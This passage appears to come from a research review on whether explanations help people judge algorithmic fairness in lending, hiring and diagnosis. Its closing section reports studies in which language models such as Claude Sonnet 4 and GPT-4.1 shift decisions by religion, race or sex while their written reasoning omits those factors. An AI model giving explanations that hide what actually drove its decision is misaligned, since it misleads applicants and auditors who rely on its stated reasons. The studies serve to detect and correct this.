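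Two of the studies found that people consider an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour. If the invented lender asked all its applicants to rate its fairness, the ratings would therefore depend partly on how many it had approved.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Seven studies asked only one question about fairness, and 16 adapted questionnaires about human decision-makers. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for the perceived fairness of algorithms. At least 23 of the 39 studies took place in the United States. Research on trust has similar problems. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers by Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), who found that many of the papers defined trust incompletely or not at all.

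### Accurate details about a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani tested whether true but uninformative details can make people trust an obviously unfair model. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It used no other information from the records of some 20,000 candidates, not even grades or class rank. It was still 93.7% accurate, because nearly all candidates pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

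Each of 83 online participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university where computer scientists had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

| | Basic details | With accuracy figures | With everything |
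|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Average trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Fairness with respect to race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They were also more satisfied with the explanation.

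In the group with basic details, 12 of 28 people (43%) reported a problem with race or gender in the predictions. The share was lower in both groups that saw more details. Only three of the 83 participants partly understood what drove the predictions, and none fully did. One law student who objected to the model assumed that it used grades and law school rankings, which were on the screen but played no part in the prediction.

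The sample had only 28 people, so the 43% who noticed a problem has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 61%. The difference in trust between the first and third groups was statistically significant, but the middle group did not differ significantly from either. Three of the four fairness ratings (on gender, overall bias and overall ethics) did not differ significantly between groups. The evidence that extra detail increases trust and agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model seem fairer.

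Correll and colleagues also designed the details to be unhelpful. They left out measures of feature importance, which would have revealed that the model relied on race and gender. For the similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that it predicted failure for every Black man. So the experiment does not test good explanations. A faithful explanation would have fit in one sentence: the model predicts failure for Black men and success for everyone else. A fairness test would have been just as short, showing a predicted pass rate of 0% for Black men and 100% for all other candidates.

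### More confidence and worse judgment

Information that accurately describes a decision can also make people overconfident. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, showed 8,860 adults five invented credit card applications. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers. Three of the decisions contained an error: the lender had used a wrong value, relied too much on one input or ignored a relevant one.

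One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with a warning that it did not always use all of it. A second group saw which inputs mattered and how much, and a third saw a mixture of the two. The fourth saw the mixture and also the exact rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that, for one successful applicant, the rule amounted to accepting anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past two years.

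People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but on average they judged the decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that someone who sees the rule may check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it is sensible. The best explanation also depended on the type of error. The full list of data helped people notice flaws in the algorithm's logic but made it harder to spot a wrong value. The experiment concerned mistakes about individual applicants, so it doesn't show whether the same details would help anyone detect unequal treatment of groups.

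### Choosing not to see the explanation

Unlike the studies above, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) let many participants choose whether to see an explanation. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who had applied for real loans of $10,000. An AI system estimated one borrower's chance of default at less than 10% and the other's at more than 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

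The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's experiment chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus and tied the others' bonus to repayment. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the scores. But when the offer of an explanation drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to decline it.

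To test whether participants simply disliked reading, Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), specifies this detail as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups then almost disappeared, and it also shrank when the offer described the explanation as purely financial. Chan concludes that people who stood to gain from following the AI preferred not to learn that it might be discriminating.

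Participants were more likely to approve both loans when they saw an explanation showing that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. That implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%, so most people still did not override the recommendation.

These results come from people with about a dollar at stake. A real loan officer has a career at stake, which could strengthen the temptation to avoid explanations, but also has to obey discrimination law. More than half of the participants declined an explanation, so a 10-point effect of incentives accounts for only part of the avoidance. Many people may have had little interest in an explanation.

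A second experiment found that people can also undervalue an explanation when they have no reason to avoid it. The AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was the reason, the AI had probably overestimated the risk. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. How much people want an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how useful it would be to them.

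### Showing people fairness results

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 show people fairness statistics or audit results and then measure their trust. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, comes close. Its results include participants' accuracy, their confidence and how often they agreed with the AI, which mostly measure decisions rather than trust. In their lending experiment, Goyal and colleagues also told participants about a model's demographic parity.

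*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. One compared the four explanation styles used by Binns and colleagues with a fifth, a certificate that reported audit findings. Whether the outcome was favourable affected perceived fairness more than the style of explanation did. The other varied how fairly an algorithm shortlisted job candidates. Participants perceived the fairer versions as fairer and trusted them more, but this does not show how they would respond to an auditor's report. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) also cites a pilot experiment on trust in fair algorithms by Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024).

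Information about groups can change people's minds. In a study that Starke and colleagues reviewed, Nyarko and colleagues (2020) found that people generally disliked using race and gender in scores for defendants awaiting trial. Support increased substantially after the researchers told them that including these attributes could improve outcomes for minorities. Applicants might react similarly to the version of the invented lender's formula that adds 3 points for women. An explanation that lists sex as an input could put them off, but some might reconsider if they also saw that using sex narrows the approval gap.

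People can also have good reasons to remain unconvinced by a fairness result. Saha and colleagues (2019), in the same review, found that people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it. An applicant who learned that the lender passed a matched-pair test, and who understood what the test leaves out, might reasonably trust the lender no more. Someone who saw only the words "certified fair" might trust it too much. Researchers could measure how common each reaction is by showing people the same certificate for lenders with large and small approval gaps, with and without a description of what the auditor tested.

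### Why a rise in trust is a poor measure

Ratings of trust and fairness can show whether people feel properly informed, what they object to and whether they might complain. These reactions have practical consequences even when they are mistaken. Starke and colleagues cite research in which job applicants who thought an algorithm had treated them unfairly were less attracted to the employer and more inclined to sue.

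But a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. Suppose researchers ask people to rate two lenders from 1 to 7, one with similar approval rates for men and women and one with a large, unjustified gap. The numbers below are invented:

| What people see | Trust in the fair lender | Trust in the unfair lender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The decision and attractive charts | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
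| The decision, the reasons and the approval and repayment figures | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.75 |

The charts produce the highest average trust, so a researcher who reported only the averages would recommend them, but they don't help people tell the lenders apart. The last row has the lowest average, but it is the only one in which trust depends on how the lender behaves, as warranted trust requires.

To measure whether people can tell a fair system from an unfair one, an experiment needs at least two systems whose fairness the researchers already know. Dodge and colleagues had two versions of their model, so they could check whether ratings fell for the one that gave weight to race. Correll and colleagues had only a bad model, so they could show that a rise in trust can be a mistake, but not whether better information would have helped people recognise a fair model. People may rate both systems correctly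 and still follow the unfair one's recommendations, so Goyal and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues also recorded participants' decisions.

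## Experiments on the decisions people make with a biased adviser

Organisations that use scoring software often leave the final decision to a person, partly in the hope that she will override unfair recommendations. Explanations are supposed to help her do this. Researchers test whether they help by giving people advice from a model with a known bias, explaining the advice to only some of them, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

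### How strongly people follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. The candidates were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. According to the University of Washington, participants showed little bias when they had no advice, but with advice they mirrored the system's bias. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was only moderately biased, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) note in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. (That is the highest figure, so the average was presumably lower.)

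An employer therefore can't assume that fair-minded recruiters will make a biased system fair. Training may help a little. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect subconscious bias.

### Explaining the advice or disclosing its bias

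Goyal and colleagues compared explanations directly with fairness evidence. Each of their 350 online participants looked at 20 loan applications and predicted whether each applicant would repay on time or late. Participants saw the model's prediction and five facts about each loan, such as its size and the borrower's occupation. These facts came from real loans on the website Prosper. The researchers also made up the borrower's sex for some participants and the borrower's college for others. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, so college was a proxy for sex.

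Goyal and colleagues produced a biased model by assigning sexes to past borrowers so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. The model learned to count being a woman, or having gone to a women's college, against an applicant. In every set of ten applications that participants saw, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

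About three-fifths of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction, a bar chart showing how much each input had contributed. After ten applications, all participants learned that the model had failed the four-fifths rule and that decision-makers should follow it to avoid discrimination. Some of those who saw the applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. The others got only a general warning about proxies, which used postcodes and race as an example. Everyone then judged ten more applications.

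The table shows the average changes, with an asterisk marking statistically significant ones. The explanation rows compare different people, while the disclosure rows compare the same people before and after disclosure.

| What the researchers added | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Impact ratio of decisions | Women's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants who saw sex** | | | |
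| Explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13 points* |
| Disclosure of bias, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | +6 points |
| Disclosure of bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | +8 points* |
| **Participants who saw college** | | | |
| Explanations | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7 points* |
| Disclosure of bias, without explanations | −0.21 | +0.04 | +3 points |
| Disclosure of bias and women's colleges, without explanations | −0.42* | +0.06 | +8 points |
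| Disclosure of bias, with explanations | −0.43* | +0.10* | +7 points* |
| Disclosure of bias and women's colleges, with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* | +10 points* |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart had a bar for sex, but not when it had a bar for college. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less equal. Participants who saw that the model counted sex against women rated it much less fair, yet they approved an average of about 0.7 fewer women each than participants who had no explanations.

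Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own ideas of prestige. With explanations, some adopted the model's low rating of women's colleges and wrote that an applicant from one "didn't go to a good college". Many of those who saw a bar for the applicant's sex said they tried to ignore it, but others weighed it along with the rest. One participant agreed that a woman would repay late because she had more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the bar for sex.

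Disclosing that the model failed the four-fifths rule had no significant effect on people who saw no explanations. The rule applies to groups, and these participants still had to decide which women to approve, one application at a time. Telling them which colleges were women's colleges made them more likely to call the model unfair but did not significantly change their decisions.

Disclosure had clearer effects on people who saw both colleges and explanations. They rated the model as less fair and made more equal decisions, especially if they knew which colleges were women's colleges. The impact ratio rose by 0.16 on average, about as much as if half the participants had each approved one more woman.

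However, explanations had already made the decisions less equal before disclosure improved them. Participants who had both explanations and full disclosure had an impact ratio only 0.03 higher than participants who had neither, which is not a significant difference. They were much better at recognising the bias, but the disclosure mostly undid the harm that explanations had done to their decisions.

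It is also possible that disclosure works without explanations and the experiment was too small to show it. Each group had 45 to 69 people. When participants saw the applicant's sex, disclosure raised the impact ratio by 0.09 whether or not they had explanations. When they saw colleges, full disclosure raised it by 0.16 with explanations and 0.06 without, but the difference of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.12. Everybody received the disclosure, so no group judged ten more applications without it. Practice may therefore account for some of the change, though the people without explanations didn't change much.

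Some people followed the model whatever they learned about it. Participants who generally trusted AI before the experiment were worse at noticing the proxy bias, and their decisions were less equal, at least before the disclosure. One participant who had read the disclosure wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### When the biased advice is accurate

In a sense, that participant was right about these data, because the researchers had assigned sex so that it helped predict repayment. Explanations raised the estimated accuracy of people's decisions by about 4 percentage points when they saw sex and about 2 points when they saw college. In the college groups, adding disclosure to the explanations brought it back down by about 2 points.

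Goyal and colleagues intended the records to represent a history of bias. If past discrimination caused women to repay late, a lender might accept slightly less accurate predictions to make access to loans more equal. Someone who took the records at face value could say that the same result shows explanations helping people use a good model. The experiment can't settle which description is better, and the same disagreement would arise over real loan records.

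Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found a similar effect using real prices. They analysed the decisions of 459 people who played travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York on behalf of clients. Each property's host had a secret asking price. A bid below that price earned nothing, while a successful bid earned the participant half of what remained of the client's budget. The best bid was therefore just above the asking price.

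Participants saw the host's race along with facts about the property. For similar properties, Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 a night and white hosts $161.80. Some participants got price predictions from a model that could learn this gap. Others got them from a model trained to predict similar prices for Black and white hosts, and a control group had no model. Half of the groups with a model also saw SHAP values, displayed as red and blue highlights. For the more biased model, the highlights showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price considerably.

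The researchers measured each bid as a share of the client's budget and compared bids to Black and white hosts:

| Participants | Median gap, all listings | Median gap, matched pair of listings |
|---|---|---|
| Less biased model | 0.4% of budget | 0.8% of budget |
| More biased model | 8.2% of budget | 3.2% of budget |
| Either model, without explanations | 1.1% of budget | 0% of budget |
| Either model, with explanations | 2.3% of budget | 3.6% of budget |

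In every row with a gap, Black hosts got the lower bids. The control group's bids were roughly equal. On a budget of $200, the more biased model produced a gap of about $16, and explanations widened the gap from about $2 to about $5. So the choice of model mattered much more than the explanations, at least across all listings.

Participants also treated similar advice differently depending on the host's race. When the more biased model predicted a price below what they would otherwise have bid, they moved further towards its prediction if the host was Black. Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that explanations led people to see the racial gap as a useful pattern in the data. The pattern was useful to people who earned more by guessing low prices correctly. A loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment has a similar reason to accept a proxy that predicts repayment.

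The effect did not last. When participants bid on ten more listings without the model, no group showed a significant racial gap. But they had used the model for only ten listings and had not learned how well they did, so the result is little evidence about people who work with a biased system for years.

In both experiments, people's decisions were more equal than the model's recommendations. Explanations reduced this benefit.

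### When the advice is wrong

An unfair recommendation can also be wrong, and overriding it then improves accuracy too. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find such mistakes. They asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus of five pence for every correct answer. The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people, describing three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

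The recommendations came from two models that agreed about all 14 people. One model used only words connected with the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used only words that predict a person's sex, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. Participants saw either no highlighting or the words that LIME highlighted as important to one of the models. Because the advice was the same, any difference between the groups must have come from the highlighting or from chance.

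Explanations did not make people more accurate. Average accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that used job-related words and 58.0% with explanations that used gendered words. These differences were not statistically significant. A participant who followed every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time.

The highlighting affected which mistakes people made. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to about 10, because participants misjudged fewer women and more men. Highlighting job-related words made the gap larger. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted also rated the model as less fair (2.5 out of 5) than those who saw job-related words highlighted (3.5).

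People who considered the model unfair overrode it more often, whether or not it was right. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. The extra overrides were good about as often as the others. They made the error rates more equal only because the model's mistakes followed a stereotype and people's overrides went against it.

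The same reaction could do harm with a different model. The version of the invented lender's formula that adds 3 points for women has explanations that mention sex, so officers might distrust it and override some of the approvals that made it fairer. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that a company could exploit such reactions by designing explanations that hide a model's use of sensitive information.

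Professional experience does not necessarily solve the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes. Two of the descriptions came without AI predictions as a baseline.

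Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

The trial measured how many diagnoses were right, not whether one group of patients did worse than another. But its results show how a hospital could miss such a difference. Suppose a model gives good advice about most patients and biased advice about a minority, and clinicians respond as they did in the trial. If the minority made up less than roughly a quarter of patients, average accuracy would still rise, even though those patients would get much worse diagnoses than without the model.

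Explanations may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. When explanations were added, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. Jabbour and colleagues also used image-based explanations. Highlighting part of an image can show a doctor where the model found its evidence, but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly.

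### Loan officers with real applicants

The most encouraging results come from *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information loan officers had, whether they worked with an AI system, and whether the system gave explanations. The short version of an applicant's file contained 12 facts, such as income and home ownership. The long version added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to places such as malls and hospitals.

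The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports these default rates:

| Who decided | Share of loans in default |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Officers with the long file | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the long file | 5.2% |
| Officers with the long file, AI and explanations | 3.1% |

Officers improved on the AI when they had both the long file and the explanations. Having only one of the two was not enough.

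The combination also reduced a gender gap. The AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play online games than women, so gaming was a proxy for sex. Lu and Zhang found that officers with explanations and plenty of information reconsidered the AI's decisions and corrected some of its mistakes by connecting the new facts with others they had overlooked. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study did not have this success with a proxy until they also received the disclosure.

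A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the right people got loans. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) therefore studied when disagreeing with an algorithm helps. Their field experiment also compared short and long files, with and without the algorithm's reasons. Loan officers and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

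In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that officers who saw the reasons did not override the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases to override. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The interviewer calls this "structured disagreement", although officers were not required to disagree. An inconsistency in the algorithm's reasons usually prompted the useful overrides. For example, an officer might notice that the algorithm recommended refusing an applicant although most of the factors it highlighted were in her favour. Officers who disagreed too much made worse decisions.

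A lender can wrongly refuse fewer applicants without becoming fairer to women. If only men benefited, the gap in true positive rates would grow. Lu gives no separate figures for men and women in the interview, so the evidence of a smaller gender gap comes from the paper with Zhang. The two papers share two researchers and have very similar designs, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmation.

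The gender gap may also have shrunk because the officers favoured women. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that Lu also worked on, found that human evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because they believed women were better borrowers. If the officers in the field experiment had similar leanings, they would have been readier to correct a bias against women than one against men, and explanations might do less for a group that officers don't favour.

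### Why the results differ

The people in these experiments had different means of checking the advice. The loan officers could compare the AI's reasons with roughly 70 facts about an applicant and with their own experience of lending. Goyal and colleagues' participants saw only five of the 14 ordinary inputs that the model used and had no experience to draw on. Lu and Zhang's comparison of short and long files suggests that this difference matters, since the reasons helped officers improve on the AI only when they had the long file.

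Correcting the bias also affected profits differently. In the lending experiments, good overrides corrected real mistakes, so both the company and the applicants gained. The travel agents had to give up some profit to bid the same for Black and white hosts. These differences can't fully explain the results, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had expertise and good reason to reject wrong advice, and explanations still did not protect them from it.

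Some proxies may be easier to question than others. A loan officer may well doubt that gaming makes someone a good borrower, while a volunteer who sees "college" in a chart may think it reasonable for a lender to consider. This is a guess, because no experiment here compared proxies that seem more reasonable with ones that seem less so.

The laboratory studies have limits that could make explanations look better or worse than they are in practice. Most participants were online volunteers who spent a few minutes on the task and had little at stake. A professional might take more care, or might be under more pressure to follow the system. The three online experiments that tested explanations used simple linear models, and less faithful explanations of complicated models could mislead people more. Most of the researchers also built in a strong bias or chose cases that showed it clearly, whereas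 a bias in real use may be weaker and harder to see in any one case.

How an organisation discloses a bias probably matters too. If the invented lender tells its officers that the approval rate for women is 65% of the rate for men, an officer considering a woman with a score of 48 still doesn't know whether to override the refusal. If the lender found from repayment records that the formula underrates people who have taken career breaks, it could report that too, and the officer could check whether this applicant had taken one.

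Goyal and colleagues would prefer to remove a known bias from the model itself, but an organisation that buys its software may be unable to do so. It would then need to tell its staff which inputs carry the bias and how large the gap is. The closest thing to this in their experiment was the list of women's colleges, and people who received it along with explanations improved their decisions the most.

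## Language models: stated reasons compared with tests on matched cases

Suppose the invented lender replaced its formula with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model could read an applicant's file, recommend refusal and write a paragraph saying that her income was too low and her credit history too short. The explanation might sound like a careful loan officer's, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the recommendation. The model writes it as it writes anything else, by predicting one piece of text after another. Unlike LIME's numbers, which come from running the model on altered cases, the written explanation involves no such check.

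Developers often have a model write out its reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before it answers. The answer then depends partly on that reasoning, because the model processes its own text as it continues. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the reasoning can still leave out something that influenced the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave early evidence that models' explanations could mask social bias in their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) took 30 questions from the same task and compared how much each fact affected the answer with how much the explanation implied it did. The GPT models' explanations regularly cited people's behaviour and left out their identity, regardless of how much identity had affected the answer.

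*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the model received. That may be true if "faithful" means only that what the reasoning does mention is accurate. But an account that leaves out religion, even if it is otherwise accurate, doesn't help a lender find out whether religion affected a decision.

### Searching for influences that the model does not mention

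Arcuschin and colleagues designed their automated test to find these omissions. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect decisions, such as religion or the formality of the writing. It does not see any decisions.
2. For each attribute, a model rewrites applications in two versions, for instance one from a member of a minority religion and one from a member of the majority religion.
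3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test shows whether the changed decisions favour one version more than chance would explain.
5. Another model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions and checks whether it cites the attribute as a justification. If it does so more than 30% of the time, the attribute does not count as an unmentioned influence.

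The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, every gender effect that the models did not mention in their stated reasons favoured women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

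The search also found influences that few auditors would have thought to test for. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally or suggested that the applicant's English was good. Another model, QwQ-32B, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, even though the job description did not mention languages.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

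The 12.4% figure probably exaggerates how much the model left out. The reported effect and its significance level imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Small changes in wording can tip a borderline case either way. If chance accounted for 130 changes in each direction, religion caused only about 90, and a model that always cited religion when it mattered would have cited it in about 26% of the changed decisions, which is already below the 30% threshold. The model actually cited religion in 12.4% of them, or about 43 decisions, so on this assumption it failed to cite religion in at least half of the cases where religion made the difference.

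Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method by instructing a model to favour certain attributes and either hide or openly state this preference. The method detected 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. But it can find only attributes that the first model generates, and screening for rewrites that changed more than intended removed 42% of these attributes.

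Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent shift in decisions caused by an attribute, whether or not it is unfair, and leave that judgment to the user. An employer hiring a technical writer could reasonably prefer a well-written application, but it is harder to see why a lender should. Religion is a clearer case, and an applicant from the majority religion would have grounds to complain about the 3.7-point difference.

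### Models that do mention the attribute

Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the seven models, wrote about demographics far more often than the others. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes treated an applicant's background as a reason to admit them, while in lending it called the background irrelevant.

The method found no unmentioned influences in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because Grok had mentioned most of the attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues say that the underlying biases still exist. A model that openly favours one race can be just as biased as one that does so without comment, but openness helps a rejected applicant, who can quote the reasoning in a complaint.

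If a model wrote that religion was "not a factor", this would count as mentioning religion and keep it off the list, even if religion had changed the decision. But Grok may really have been less biased in some respects. Of 30 attributes that influenced the other models without being mentioned, 10 were left off Grok's list because it mentioned them and 17 because their effect was not statistically significant. An auditor who cares about fairness should therefore report the gap in decisions for every attribute, including those the model mentions.

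### Realistic prompts and changes inside the model

The rest of the prompt can create a gap between matched candidates that a test with a simpler prompt would miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap between Black and White candidates in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

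These figures are averages over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The gap reached 15 points with particular combinations of model, context and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. They persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed one plausible cause, the language about diversity, from the company description for Meta.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning by keyword and with another language model, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then checked the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and again found no such mention. Some of those decisions may have changed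 by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain them all because the overall gap was 10 to 11 points.

Next they tried changing the models themselves. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. If one averages the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, the difference between the averages gives a direction that carries information about sex. Karvonen and Marks moved every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. Suppose men average 2 on it and women average 6. After the edit, everybody is at 4. In symbols,

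v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

where v is the list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the candidate's position along it, and b is the midpoint. They did the same for race, throughout the model.

In the four open models they edited, this usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, a clue that deleting names would not have removed. The editing lowered Mistral's score on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points and the smaller Gemma model's by 3.7.

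This example shows that looking inside a model can make it fairer. But matched pairs revealed the problem, and only another round of them could show that the edit had solved it. Information about sex might remain elsewhere in the activations or affect decisions in untested contexts. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

Written reasoning is a less dependable remedy. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions where a gender stereotype suggests an answer but the correct answer is that nobody can tell. With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral-7B's score on one set of questions rose from 64% to 95%, but QwQ's score on another fell from 85% to 68%. The models' activations usually still contained information that predicted whether the answer would be stereotyped. *Small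 Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for explanations may increase bias in hiring.

### Hiring, pay and newer models

A model can favour women on one question and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models three questions about identical résumés. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men and generally rated women as more qualified, but most offered women less pay. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar. Asking for a reason made the models less likely to hire anyone but did not reliably reduce the differences between the sexes. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

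A larger study from November found a similar pay gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Male versions got higher average estimates than female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

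However, the versions differed in more than names and pronouns. The researchers used words like "understanding" in women's résumés and "technical" in men's to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they gave both sexes the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one of the four when they acted as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

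In the same follow-up, the models' recommendations described women as warmer and used fewer words about ambition or competence for them. These differences mostly reflected the words that the researchers had put in the résumés, though they could be mistaken for stereotyping. A reader could not tell from the models' written reasons alone how much the candidate's sex had mattered.

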